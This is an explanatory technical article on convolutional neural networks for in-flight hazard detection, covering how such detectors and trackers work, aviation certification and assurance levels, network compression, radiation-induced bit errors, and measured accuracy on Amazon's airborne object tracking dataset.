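# Convolutional neural networks for detecting hazards in flight: reliability, failure and certification

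## What in-flight image classifiers do and what aviation requires of them

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that applies small learned filters across an image, combines the results into features, and uses those features to predict what the image contains. Avionics developers use CNNs to detect hazards such as other aircraft, birds and obstacles in images from aircraft cameras. Computer vision researchers usually judge a network by its average accuracy on test images, whereas aviation safety engineers start from the worst outcome a component could contribute to and ask how likely that outcome is per hour of flight.

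*Daedalean PilotEye*, a 2025 article from AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes a typical case using an imagined scene. A light aircraft is flying at 3,000 feet in fine weather when a glider descends through its projected path. The glider doesn't appear on the pilot's traffic display because it carries neither ADS-B Out, which broadcasts an aircraft's position, nor FLARM, a collision-warning device. A camera on the engine cowling captures the glider, and the software has to report it early enough for the pilot to think and turn. The scene illustrates what Daedalean, the Zurich company that develops the PilotEye detection software, hopes to deliver.

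A rough calculation shows what "early enough" means. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) places most of the activity of such systems in the final minute before a collision. If the light aircraft flies at 120 knots and meets the glider head-on at 60, they close three nautical miles in that minute. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by Daedalean and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), gives an image width of 4,290 pixels. Spread over the 60-degree forward view that Hughes gives for PilotEye, an image of that size would show a 15-metre wingspan three nautical miles away as about ten pixels wide, and a fuselage one metre deep as less than one pixel high. Daedalean similarly says that an aircraft several nautical miles away takes up only a couple of pixels.

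### Uses, and what a camera adds

Traffic detection covers more than aeroplanes. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* gives the range as "from birds to helicopters", and AOPA adds parachutes and wires. In the magazine, Bas Gouverneur, chief executive of the developer, Daedalean, claims that the network can reliably analyse wires only a few pixels wide.

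Near the ground, other tasks include finding the runway and guiding the aircraft to it, which Daedalean's *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (2021) covers. AIN (2025) reports commercial interest in spotting runway incursions and animals at smaller airports. According to Aviation Today (2021), the PilotEye design can pick out safe landing areas in an emergency. CNNs can also classify camera or radar images of cloud or precipitation.

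Airliners already detect one another with the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and calculates their range from the time each reply takes. This works only with cooperative traffic, meaning aircraft that carry the right equipment. Birds carry no transponders, and Katz and colleagues point out that gliders and ultralights may not either. Radar can detect such non-cooperative traffic, and some drone systems use it for this purpose. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Vigilant Aerospace tests FlightHorizon PILOT Detect-and-Avoid system* describes two versions of one system, one with only a transponder receiver and a larger one that adds a compact radar.

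A camera also requires nothing from the other aircraft, shows direction in fine detail, and produces a picture that the crew can check for themselves. But it needs light and reasonably clear air, and a single image doesn't directly measure distance. Cima and colleagues therefore present their camera system as a supplement to an existing detect-and-avoid function, which finds other traffic and keeps the aircraft clear of it, and they rule out using the camera system as a replacement.

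### How a convolutional network works

A colour image is a grid of numbers, with three brightness values (red, green and blue) for each pixel. The network in Cima and colleagues takes in square tiles of 512 by 512 pixels, or 786,432 numbers at a time. A filter is a far smaller grid of numbers, called weights, often three by three. To apply it, the program lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight that covers it, and adds up the nine products. Here is a made-up example in one colour channel, with brightness running from 0 to 9 and a dark speck against a bright sky:

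$$
\text{patch}=\begin{pmatrix}9&9&9\\9&2&9\\9&9&9\end{pmatrix}\qquad
\text{filter}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&-8&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}
$$

The eight outer pixels contribute 8 × 9 = 72 and the centre contributes 2 × (−8) = −16, so the result is 56. Over empty sky, where all nine values are 9, the result is 72 − 72 = 0. At the edge of a darker cloud, where every row of the patch is 9, 5, 5, the result is 52 − 40 = 12. This filter therefore responds strongly to an isolated dark dot, weakly to an edge and not at all to plain sky.

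Sliding the filter across the whole tile produces a grid of responses called the feature map. An activation function then typically sets negative responses to zero, and pooling shrinks the map, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block. A block holding 56, 0, 12 and 0 becomes a single 56. Later filters work on these maps instead of the pixels, so they can respond to combinations of dots and edges, and eventually to something like a wing joined to a fuselage.

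The network that Cima and colleagues sketch has three such rounds before it makes its predictions. If each round halves the width and height, a 512-by-512 tile becomes a 64-by-64 grid, and the ten-pixel glider shrinks to little more than one cell. Pooling saves computation but makes small, distant objects harder to detect.

Nobody writes the weights by hand. Engineers collect images, usually from flights, and people mark the objects in them. During training the network makes a prediction for a labelled image, and a loss function turns the gap between prediction and label into one number, *L*. A backward pass through the layers then works out, for every weight *w*, how *L* would change if that weight changed slightly. Training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

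$$
w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}
$$

where η sets the size of the step. The cycle repeats over the whole collection of images, many times, for millions of weights. Daedalean then fixes the weights before the software goes into an aircraft, so the network does not go on learning in flight, and Gouverneur told AOPA that the same input always produces the same output.

### Detection, misses and false alarms

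Strictly speaking, a classifier gives one label to a whole image, such as "contains an aircraft". A pilot also needs to know where to look, so most of the systems discussed here are object detectors, which output boxes around objects, each with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

Cima and colleagues explain that a detector usually produces a score for each class plus one for "no object". In one of their examples, the scores are 0.45 for fixed-wing aircraft, 0.45 for rotorcraft and 0.1 for no object. The type of aircraft is undecided, but the combined score for an object in the box is 0.9, and a pilot would want a warning for either type.

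A detector can miss a real hazard (a false negative) or report one that is not there (a false positive, or false alarm). Recall is the share of real objects that the system detects, and precision is the share of its detections that are real objects. If a set of test images contains 100 aircraft and the detector draws 120 boxes, 90 of which each fall on a different aircraft, it has missed 10 aircraft and raised 30 false alarms. Its recall is 90 per cent and its precision is 75 per cent. Engineers can usually trade recall for precision, or the reverse, by changing the confidence level at which the system reports a detection.

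Precision also depends on how much empty sky the test includes. A system that reports once a second, the example rate in Cima and colleagues, makes 3,600 reports an hour. If one report in a thousand contained a false alarm, the pilot would see three or four an hour, perhaps on a flight that met no unannounced traffic. False alarms also reduce safety, because they distract pilots and reduce their trust in the system. Katz and colleagues record that TCAS, which uses no camera, has long issued too many nuisance alerts in busy airspace.

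### Failure conditions and assurance levels

Aviation authorities measure risk per flight hour, and recall per image does not convert directly into that unit. They start with failure conditions, which are effects on the aircraft and its occupants that one or more failures or errors have contributed to. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for large aeroplanes from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), grades failure conditions by severity and sets a target for the maximum probability of each grade. FAA guidance from 2011 for small aeroplanes uses the same grades but has four sets of targets for different types of aeroplane. The table compares the targets for large aeroplanes with those for aeroplanes in the lightest class, which typically have one piston engine and weigh no more than 6,000 pounds.

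| Failure condition | Typical effect | Large aeroplanes, per flight hour | Lightest class, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ |

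The probability limits for catastrophic failures come from rough historical estimates. In the 1960s the British authority that certified Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to aircraft systems, which left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems. It later assumed that an aeroplane had about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally, which gave 10⁻⁹ per hour for each. For light aeroplanes the FAA started from a fatal accident rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour in restricted visibility, again attributed a tenth to systems, and divided the result among ten failure conditions to reach 10⁻⁶ per hour for each.

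Some small aircraft may also have to meet a strict target. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that EASA plans to apply a target of 10⁻⁹ to electric vertical take-off aircraft that carry passengers over congested areas.

A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight, so no test programme can confirm such a figure directly. Manufacturers instead use component failure rates and redundancy to argue that a system meets it. For large aeroplanes, the FAA separately requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

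This arithmetic suits parts that break at random, but a design mistake is present in every copy of the product from the first day. Authorities deal with such mistakes through development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The development assurance level (DAL) sets how rigorous that work must be, from A, the strictest, to E. In the FAA's table for commuter aeroplanes, a primary system needs level A if its failure could be catastrophic, B if hazardous, C if major and D if minor. For the lightest class of aeroplane, level C is enough even if failure could be catastrophic.

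A missed detection by a CNN fits neither category well. The processor may be working properly and the code may carry out every multiplication correctly, but the CNN still misses the glider because of the weights it learned in training.

### Written requirements and learned behaviour

Conventional avionics software begins with written requirements. Programmers write code for each requirement, reviewers trace the code back to it, and tests show that the software meets it. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* calls this documentation and verification the foundation of software certification.

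An engineer can write a requirement for a CNN just as easily, for example that it must detect any glider within three nautical miles, but can't trace that requirement to specific code, because no line corresponds to "glider". The behaviour is spread over millions of weights, and Gouverneur told AOPA that there are too many for a person to trace how they affect the output.

Exhaustive testing is impossible because, with 256 brightness levels per value, the number of possible 512-by-512 colour tiles has about 1.9 million digits. Conventional image-processing code has just as many possible inputs, but a reviewer can often work out from its logic how it will handle whole families of images. Confidence in a CNN depends mostly on whether the training and test images resemble what the camera will capture in service.

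EASA's approach is learning assurance, a set of planned activities to show that a trained model meets its requirements. These activities cover data, training, testing and implementation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the corresponding European rules were still at the proposal stage in September 2026.

Learning assurance depends on a clearly stated operational design domain (ODD), the conditions, such as altitude, light and weather, in which the network is meant to operate. Werner (2025) explains in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* that the ODD applies specifically to the machine-learning part, while a separate operational domain describes the conditions for the whole system. Werner adds that developers use the ODD to manage their data. For example, if the ODD includes low sun, the data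 must include images taken in low sun.

The operating conditions that Cima and colleagues list for their traffic detector show what an ODD might contain:

- daytime flight in visual weather conditions, from one hour after sunrise to one hour before sunset
- a minimum height of 300 feet above the ground
- pitch of up to 30 degrees and roll of up to 60 degrees in either direction

Recall measured under these conditions gives no assurance of performance at dusk or in cloud. The term "visual conditions" is also coarse. It covers clear blue sky, haze and a bright, broken cloud layer, and a detector may perform differently in each. EASA has left developers to work out how to write an ODD. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, proposes a tabular format.

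### Advice to a pilot and commands to the aircraft

The assurance a detector needs also depends on what receives its output. Cima and colleagues describe two concepts with identical operating conditions. In the first, detected traffic appears on a cockpit display and the pilot decides what to do. In the second, the same information goes to a flight computer that can manoeuvre the aircraft without a pilot. EASA makes a similar distinction in its levels of AI. Level 1 covers assistance to a human, Level 2 covers cooperation between human and machine, and Level 3 covers advanced automation.

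Existing collision avoidance systems such as TCAS warn the pilot in stages. TCAS first issues a traffic alert, which helps the pilot find the other aircraft by eye. If the threat grows, it issues a resolution advisory, which recommends a specific climb or descent. Its logic allows the pilot five seconds to respond to the advisory.

When a purely advisory system misses a hazard, the pilot is roughly as safe as they would have been without the camera, provided they have kept looking out of the window. A false alarm distracts the pilot. If the system commands the manoeuvre, a false alarm can turn the aircraft off a safe path, and there is no pilot to catch a hazard the system misses.

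The FAA's guidance for large aeroplanes lets a manufacturer rely on the crew to deal with a failure only after checking that the system gives an indication, that the crew will recognise it and that they can act in time. An undetected glider produces no indication, so the argument for an advisory system has to rest on the pilot's own lookout and on other equipment. Daedalean (2022) applied similar reasoning to its own products, planning level C for a pilot aid in light aircraft and up to level A for a fully autonomous flight control system.

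## How a camera frame becomes a tracked hazard

The traffic detector that Cima and colleagues describe turns camera frames into a list of nearby aircraft, with a position and a time to collision for each. Only one step uses a neural network. Conventional software prepares the image beforehand and links the network's results over time afterwards. The design comes from a project that ended in May 2021, so Daedalean's current products may differ in detail.

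Suppose the lens spreads 60 degrees across the frame's width of 4,290 pixels, and an aircraft with a 10-metre wingspan approaches head-on from 3 kilometres away. Its wings span 0.19 degrees, or about 14 pixels at the frame's average of 71.5 pixels per degree. An ordinary lens gives fewer pixels per degree in the middle of the picture, so the wings would span nearer 12 pixels there. At a closing speed of 120 metres per second, the two aircraft would collide in 25 seconds.

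### From the frame to the tiles

The camera produces a colour image of 4,290 by 2,800 pixels, or about 12 million. Its global shutter exposes every pixel at the same moment, so a fast turn doesn't skew the picture. No later step can recover what the camera fails to record. Cima and colleagues show a helicopter that covers a single pixel of a 12-megapixel image. A dark aircraft against dark ground may have almost no contrast.

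The software first masks the parts of the image that show the aircraft itself, such as the engine cowling. This prevents those parts from causing false alarms, but too large a mask also hides real traffic. The software then normalises each colour channel by shifting and scaling its brightness values to a fixed mean and standard deviation. This brightens a dim image without restoring lost detail, and it amplifies the camera's noise along with any traffic in view.

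Next, the software cuts the frame into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels, because hardware memory usually limits how much the network can process at once. Covering the frame takes 54 tiles, in nine columns and six rows, with some padding at the edges. If the tiles don't overlap, a boundary can split the approaching aircraft, leaving seven pixels of wing on either side, and each half is harder to detect than the whole. An overlap of 64 pixels would keep any aircraft of that size intact in at least one tile, but it would raise the number of tiles to 70 and the computing load by about 30 per cent.

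Very close objects cause the opposite problem, because they are too large for one tile. The operating limits in the report set a minimum detection distance of 10 metres, but a 10-metre wingspan fills the width of a tile at about 80 metres. At shorter distances, the software would have to join partial detections or also run the network on a shrunken copy of the frame.

### Merging the boxes

The CNN processes each tile separately and outputs boxes with class scores, which are not necessarily reliable probabilities. The software then converts the box positions from tile to frame coordinates.

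Detectors often draw several boxes around one aircraft, and overlapping tiles add more duplicates. A common remedy is non-maximum suppression, which keeps the box with the highest score and deletes any other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount. Developers usually measure the overlap of boxes *A* and *B* as their shared area divided by the total area they cover, called intersection over union (IoU):

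$$
\text{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{\text{area}(A\cap B)}{\text{area}(A\cup B)}
$$

When two boxes have an intersection over union (IoU) above a threshold, here 0.5, the software deletes the one with the lower confidence score. If two boxes around the same aircraft are each 14 pixels wide and 4 high, and one lies 3 pixels to the right of the other, they share 44 of the 68 pixels they cover together. The IoU is 0.65, so the software deletes one box. If the offset is 5 pixels, the IoU falls to 0.47, and the software keeps both boxes and counts one aircraft as two. With a lower threshold, the software would delete more duplicates but might also delete the box around one of two aircraft flying close together.

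Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating ViSafe*, call box overlap unreliable for small objects for the same reason. Their vision-only collision avoidance system for drones instead predicts the centre of each object and how far that centre has moved since the previous frame. A second, smaller network then checks a crop of the image around each detection and rejects those that don't look like aircraft. This improves precision, but any real aircraft it rejects is missed.

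### The tracker

A detection in a single frame does not show which way an object is moving, and it may be a false alarm. The tracker links detections from successive frames into tracks, each of which should correspond to one object in the air.

The software has to subtract the camera aircraft's own movement before it can track an approaching aircraft. In a turn of 3 degrees per second, everything in the picture shifts by about 215 pixels between two frames taken a second apart, 15 times the width of the approaching aircraft. A 10% error in that correction would misplace the aircraft by more than its wingspan.

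In the design Cima and colleagues describe, the tracker creates a tentative track from any detection that fits no existing track, and leaves it out of the output until there is enough evidence to confirm it. The tracker then associates new detections with the track, extrapolates its position when a detection is missing, and deletes it when detections stop. The table follows the invented encounter, assuming one frame per second and three detections to confirm a track.

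| Time | Distance | Network's result | Tracker's action | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 3,000 m | Detection | Creates a tentative track | None |
| 1 s | 2,880 m | Detection | Associates it with the track | None |
| 2 s | 2,760 m | Detection | Associates it and confirms the track | Measured position |
| 3 s | 2,640 m | Miss, against dark woodland | Extrapolates the track | Extrapolated position |
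| 4 s | 2,520 m | Detection | Associates it with the track | Measured position |

By the time the aircraft appears in the output, 23 of the 25 seconds remain. A stricter confirmation rule would remove more false alarms that last only a frame or two, but each extra second of waiting brings the aircraft 120 metres closer. Confirmation removes few of the false alarms that persist, such as those from a mark on the lens, and errors in neighbouring frames often have the same cause.

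If the misses had continued, the tracker would eventually have deleted the track. The next detection would have started a new tentative track, and the aircraft would have stayed out of the output for two more seconds. Waiting longer before deleting a track avoids such gaps, but it can leave an aircraft in the output after it has gone. Extrapolation also gives a wrong position if the other aircraft turns. When two aircraft cross in the picture, association can fail and the tracker can swap their tracks.

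Cima and colleagues keep their tracker in conventional code because this makes the safety analysis easier, although other developers have built trackers that learn from data. The system outputs the current tracks about once a second. Each track has a number, a category, a time to collision, a relative position, a size, the uncertainties and a label that distinguishes measured from extrapolated values. A separate signal reports the health of the system. Below 300 feet above the ground, the software suppresses the output because traffic on the ground could set off alerts, and the health signal indicates when the output is suppressed.

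Time to collision and distance are the hardest of these values to obtain from one camera. An aircraft on a collision course at constant speed stays in almost the same place in the picture and only grows. If its width in pixels is *w*, the time remaining is

$$
\tau=\frac{w}{dw/dt}
$$

In the example, the width grows from 13.7 to 14.2 pixels in the first second. A half-pixel error in one box could therefore roughly halve the estimate or make it many times too long, and opposite errors of that size in both boxes could make the aircraft appear to recede. Measuring over several seconds helps but adds further delay. Distance is ambiguous too, because a 5-metre drone at 1.5 kilometres appears as wide as a 10-metre aircraft at 3 kilometres.

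Kapoor and colleagues train their network to estimate distance from the image, and they found these estimates noisier than those of direction. They smooth both with Kalman filters, which combine a prediction from past motion with each new measurement, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. They use separate filters for distance and direction because a single filter let the noisy distance estimates degrade the direction estimates.

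### Range, resolution and computing time

More pixels give earlier warning, but the computing load grows with the square of the detection range. The table uses the 60-degree lens and the closing speed from the example and assumes, for illustration, that the wingspan must cover 14 pixels for the detector to work reliably.

| Image width | Computing load per frame | Range at 14 pixels | Time before collision |
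|---|---|---|---|
| 2,145 pixels | One quarter | 1.5 km | 12.5 s |
| 4,290 pixels | 1 | 3 km | 25 s |
| 8,580 pixels | 4 | 6 km | 50 s |

A 30-degree lens would also double the range without adding to the processing load per camera, but covering the same width of sky would take twice as many cameras side by side. Cima and colleagues specify a field of view of 220 degrees horizontally and 66 degrees vertically, although they analyse only one camera. With the example lens, the full view would take at least eight cameras, in two rows of four. By the estimate in their appendix, Daedalean's networks need 2 to 5 trillion operations per second per camera, so eight cameras would need 16 to 40 trillion.

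A higher frame rate also increases the processing load. At one frame per second, a processor that works through the 54 tiles in turn has 18.5 milliseconds for each, and at six frames per second it has about 3. At a lower frame rate, the tracker can fill the gaps between frames by extrapolation, but it takes longer to confirm a new track.

Kapoor and colleagues chose lower resolution and a higher frame rate. Their system processes frames of 1,224 by 1,024 pixels from two cameras, eight times a second, on an Nvidia Orin AGX, a compact computer with a graphics processor. The network first searches the whole frame, then examines small crops around the most likely locations. This limits the computation needed for the second pass, but that pass can't detect an aircraft if the first pass missed it. The team flew about 80 hours of tests, with closing speeds of up to 144 kilometres per hour (40 metres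 per second), a third of the speed in the example.

### Compressing the network for the aircraft

Developers train networks on powerful computers with no real-time deadline. The flight computer has to deliver every result on time with limited power and memory, and Cima and colleagues require it to operate between −15 and +55 °C. They estimate that a detector processing six 12-megapixel frames per second could need about 10 trillion operations per second and have about 100 million weights. Developers therefore usually compress the network before installing it.

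Quantisation replaces the 32-bit floating-point numbers used in training with smaller integers, typically of 8 bits. For values between α and β and integers of *n* bits, a common method calculates a step size *s*, converts each value *x* to an integer *Q(x)*, and recovers an approximation *x′* when needed:

$$
s=\frac{\beta-\alpha}{2^n-1},\qquad Q(x)=\text{round}\left(\frac{x}{s}\right)-z,\qquad x'=s\,\bigl(Q(x)+z\bigr)
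$$

Here *z* shifts the result into the range of the integers. Suppose a layer's weights lie between −0.512 and 0.508. With 8 bits, the step is 0.004 and *z* is zero. A weight of 0.1234 becomes the integer 31, which represents 0.124, and a weight of 0.001 becomes zero. A single unusually large weight can widen the range and make every step larger.

The network's intermediate values need quantising too, and their range depends on the image. The software can calculate the range for each image, which takes time in flight, or developers can fix it in advance from sample images. If those samples leave out low sun, strong responses to glare may exceed it, and the software will cut them off at the limit of that range. A third method, quantisation-aware training, simulates the rounding during training so that the weights adjust to it.

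Recent measurements show that quantisation reduces accuracy by anything from almost nothing to several percentage points. *Efficient FPGA-accelerated Convolutional Neural Networks for Cloud Detection on CubeSats* (2025) reports that 8-bit versions of several cloud detectors lost 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of accuracy after quantisation-aware training. The detectors ran on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic circuits the developer can configure. In *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance via Automated End-to-End Optimization and Deployment of DNNs* (2026), an 8-bit network for very small drones matched the 90 per cent accuracy of an earlier 16-bit version.

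A ship detector for satellites lost more accuracy when quantised. *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction* (2026) compares the original network with a quantised version on Versal, a family of embedded chips. Average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall, fell from 86 to 81 per cent. Precision at a given threshold held steady or rose slightly, but recall dropped by about 8 percentage points because the quantised network gave most ships lower scores. Lowering the score threshold to 0.10 recovered most of the missed ships but added false alarms.

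Small ships in large images resemble distant aircraft more closely than cloud does, so the satellite result is probably the better warning for traffic detection. That result also means a threshold chosen on the training computer may be wrong for the compressed network.

Pruning removes the weights or whole filters that contribute least to the result. Developers score the parts of a trained network, remove the lowest-scoring ones, train the rest again and repeat. Cima and colleagues cite an experiment on VGG-16, a standard image classifier, in which pruning removed about 30 per cent of the calculations while the error on a set of small test images fell from 6.75 to 6.60 per cent. In the cloud detection study, pruning cut the weights of one network by up to 98.6 per cent and its calculations by 90.7 per cent, and it lowered the detectors' accuracy by another 0.1 to 0.3 per cent.

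Other networks tolerate less pruning. *A lightweight convolutional neural network for target detection in an edge environment* (2026) found that a pruning threshold of 0.8 damaged some layers so badly that the network could no longer learn. A threshold of 0.7 caused a slight loss, which the developers recovered through distillation, a method that trains a small network to imitate a larger one. A smaller network also does not always run faster. *Design and Implementation of a Lightweight Object Detection System* (2025) found that pruning reduced the accuracy of a detector for vehicles and people without making it significantly faster. If pruning only sets scattered weights to zero, many processors still carry out the multiplications by zero.

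### Timing and the choice of processor

The relevant measure of speed for a flight computer is worst-case execution time, the longest a calculation can take. If a system must produce an output every second, and a frame normally takes 0.6 seconds to process but occasionally takes 1.4, the system will sometimes miss its deadline even though its average is under a second.

A plain CNN performs the same number of calculations on an empty tile as on one with an aircraft in it, so its running time is fairly easy to predict. The time needed for merging boxes and tracking varies more, because a flock of birds can produce dozens of boxes, and the number of pairs to compare grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes. Developers can limit the number of boxes, but the limit may then exclude a real aircraft.

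Some ways of speeding up a network also make its timing less regular. *BlankSkip* (2026) describes an early-exit detector for very small drones, in which the network can skip its last layers on some images. This raises the average number of frames per second with little loss of accuracy. The longest processing time per frame stays about the same, because some frames still need the whole network.

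The processor can also make timing hard to predict. Cima and colleagues found that ordinary processors with certification evidence were too slow for this kind of network. Graphics processors (GPUs) are fast enough, but Daedalean prefers FPGAs, for reasons given in an appendix that Cima and colleagues withheld until January 2024. A modern GPU distributes work among thousands of processing units, using scheduling methods that manufacturers keep secret. Its speed may change with temperature and voltage. Manufacturers also switch off faulty regions of some chips, so two chips sold as the same product can route data differently and take different amounts of time to do the same work. Daedalean writes that it could not get enough information for more than a basic safety analysis, even after signing confidentiality agreements.

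This is a developer's defence of its own choice, and it describes the market in 2021. An FPGA gives the developer more control over the circuits, but the developer then has to design and verify them. Kapoor and colleagues ran their detector in flight on a GPU-based computer, although a research flight doesn't require certification evidence for every component.

### Memory errors caused by radiation

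High-energy particles can flip a stored bit without damaging the chip. A recent case involved flight controls with no neural network. In November 2025, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls of A320-family aircraft. ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025) traces the finding to an incident on a JetBlue flight. According to AirlineGeeks' *A320 Fleet Hit With Emergency Flight-Control Directive*, the corruption could cause an elevator movement that the pilots had not commanded and that could exceed the aircraft's structural limits. EASA (2026) lists version L104 of the control computer as affected and version L103+ as serviceable.

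BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *The Sun's fury could spoil your next holiday* (2026) reports on a University of Surrey-led study of extreme solar events at cruising altitudes of 8 to 14 kilometres, which found that particles from these events can trigger errors in aircraft electronics. The traffic detector must work up to at least 25,000 feet (7.6 kilometres), just below that range.

The effect of a flipped bit depends on its position in the number. In a signed 8-bit weight, 3 is stored as 00000011. Flipping the last bit gives 2, which will rarely matter, while flipping the first gives −125. In a 32-bit floating-point weight of 0.5, flipping one bit can give about 1.7 × 10³⁸, so quantisation to 8 bits limits how wrong a single weight can become. A network with 100 million 8-bit weights has 800 million bits that could flip.

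The effect of a bit flip also depends on how long it lasts. A flip in an intermediate value corrupts one tile of one frame, and the tracker can often keep the track going despite it. A flip in a stored weight affects every tile until the computer reloads the network, so it can cause the same miss repeatedly.

Researchers study these errors by injecting them. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) simulates flips in the circuits of an 8-bit neural network processor. Simulation lets researchers follow an error through the calculation in more detail than a particle-beam test does. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) used more than three million hours of simulator time to study GPU faults that produce a wrong result without warning. Some faults turned results into zeros, infinities or invalid numbers. Most of the faults that flipped bits flipped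 more than one, so a developer who tests only single flips will miss much of what can go wrong on such a chip.

Neither result shows directly how many aircraft a detector would miss. *Hardware Utilization and Inference Performance of Edge Object Detection Under Fault Injection* (2026) comes closer. It reports tests of detectors from the widely used YOLO family on an Nvidia Jetson Nano, a small computer with a GPU. Under injected faults, YOLOv10s kept 89.1 per cent of its detections on average and 70.2 per cent in the worst case. YOLOv11s kept 91.5 per cent on average. These figures pool all the injected faults, so they don't show the effect of a single flipped bit.

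Protecting against bit flips takes extra hardware and power. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that it uses to repair a flip. Designers can also duplicate a circuit and compare the two results, or triplicate it and take a majority vote. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) proposes also training the network to tolerate random flips, which takes less hardware and power. *ESupNNet* (2026) adds a second network to detect when corrupted weights have caused the first to misclassify. Both methods need testing on the flight hardware, and the second network also needs assurance because it is a learned component.

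### Why test results do not carry over automatically

Even an uncompressed network can behave differently on another computer. Developers usually export it in a common file format that lists its operations and weights. The flight computer's software then carries out those operations in its own way, and it may treat the edges of an image differently from the training software or assume different default settings. Developers also have to turn off or change functions used only in training, such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, when they move the network.

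The order of additions can also change the result, because computers round after each step. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, since the format can't represent 100,000,001. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Differences inside a network are usually far smaller, but they can move a score near the threshold across it.

The most convincing evidence would be a proof that the two versions give the same output for every possible image. Cima and colleagues consider this unrealistic after most kinds of compression. A weaker condition requires the outputs to stay close. If *f* is the trained network, *Tf* the version on the aircraft and *m* a measure of the difference between their outputs, the condition is

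$$
m\bigl(f(x),\,Tf(x)\bigr)<\varepsilon \quad\text{for every image } x
$$

where ε is a small tolerance. Weaker still is a requirement that the outputs agree on average, and for a traffic detector this can be badly misleading. Suppose every frame contains one aircraft in one of its 54 tiles. If the two versions agree on all the empty tiles but the flight version misses 5 per cent of the aircraft that the original found, they still agree on 99.9 per cent of tiles. A useful comparison has to count the tiles with aircraft separately, and preferably the small and distant ones on their own.

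Cima and colleagues recommend pruning and quantising during the original training where possible, then measuring the finished network on the flight computer. The statistical guarantees for unseen images generally depend on the type of network, the amount of data and the measured error, not on how training produced the weights. Developers can therefore derive these guarantees directly for the compressed network, provided the mathematics covers networks of that type.

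Running the test on a flight computer is slow because flight computers are not built to process large collections of images. At one frame per second, a million test frames would take eleven and a half days. Developers should still compare the results with those from the training computer, since a large gap would point to a mistake in the conversion.

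## Detecting aircraft, drones and birds: measured accuracy and typical errors

Researchers test networks for airborne objects in two ways. Some run the network on whole frames filmed in flight, where it has to find an aircraft a few pixels wide against sky and ground, as a detect-and-avoid system must. Others skip this step by supplying photographs already cropped around the object, so the network only has to assign a class. Accuracy on cropped photographs is often above 90 per cent, while a good detector may find fewer than half of the labelled aircraft in full frames.

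### Amazon's recordings and contest

In 2021 Prime Air, Amazon's drone delivery business, released a set of videos recorded from aircraft in flight. AWS's *Airborne Object Tracking Dataset* lists 4,943 sequences of about two minutes each at ten frames a second, or roughly 164 hours. Of the 5.9 million images, 3.3 million contain no airborne object. According to the contest page, AIcrowd's *Airborne Object Tracking Challenge*, the purpose is to address the risk that a drone may meet unforeseen airborne objects or fixed obstacles even on a carefully planned route.

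*AirTrack* (Ghosh, Patrikar and colleagues, 2022) describes the images in more detail. The frames are greyscale and measure 2,448 by 2,048 pixels. Where the labels include distance, the middle half of the values lies between 600 and 2,000 metres. The objects cover between 4 and 1,000 square pixels, equivalent to squares from 2 by 2 to about 32 by 32 pixels. Around 80 per cent of the targets are above the horizon and 19 per cent below it. Of the planned encounters, 55 per cent would count as potential collision courses.

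AIcrowd, which hosts machine-learning contests, scored entries on the share of encounters they detected and on their false alarms per hour. It published entries with more than 0.5 false alarms an hour but did not rank them. In the final ranking, the winner detected 95.1 per cent of encounters with 0.30 false alarms an hour, and the runner-up detected 83.5 per cent with 0.46. The third-ranked entry detected only 43.7 per cent. The organisers' baseline detected 72.8 per cent but exceeded the limit, with 0.61 false alarms an hour.

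These are the most independent results in this field, because the developers did not score their own systems, but they rest on few events. The winner's unrounded scores are consistent with 98 detections in 103 encounters and four false alarms in about 13 hours of video. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are therefore wide, at 89 to 98 per cent for detection and about 0.1 to 0.8 an hour for false alarms, so the winner's true false-alarm rate could have been above the limit. The full list of entries, AIcrowd's *Airborne Detection and Tracking Benchmark*, includes another attempt by the same participant, which by the same arithmetic raised one fewer false alarm and missed four more encounters.

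### Single frames and whole encounters

Ghosh and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University trained their own detector on 90 per cent of the Amazon data and kept 10 per cent for evaluation. They do not explain whether they split the data by flight or by frame. Splitting by frame would inflate the score, because frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical and the network would be tested on images very similar to those it was trained on. They also do not describe a separate validation set, so they may have used the evaluation images to make choices during development.

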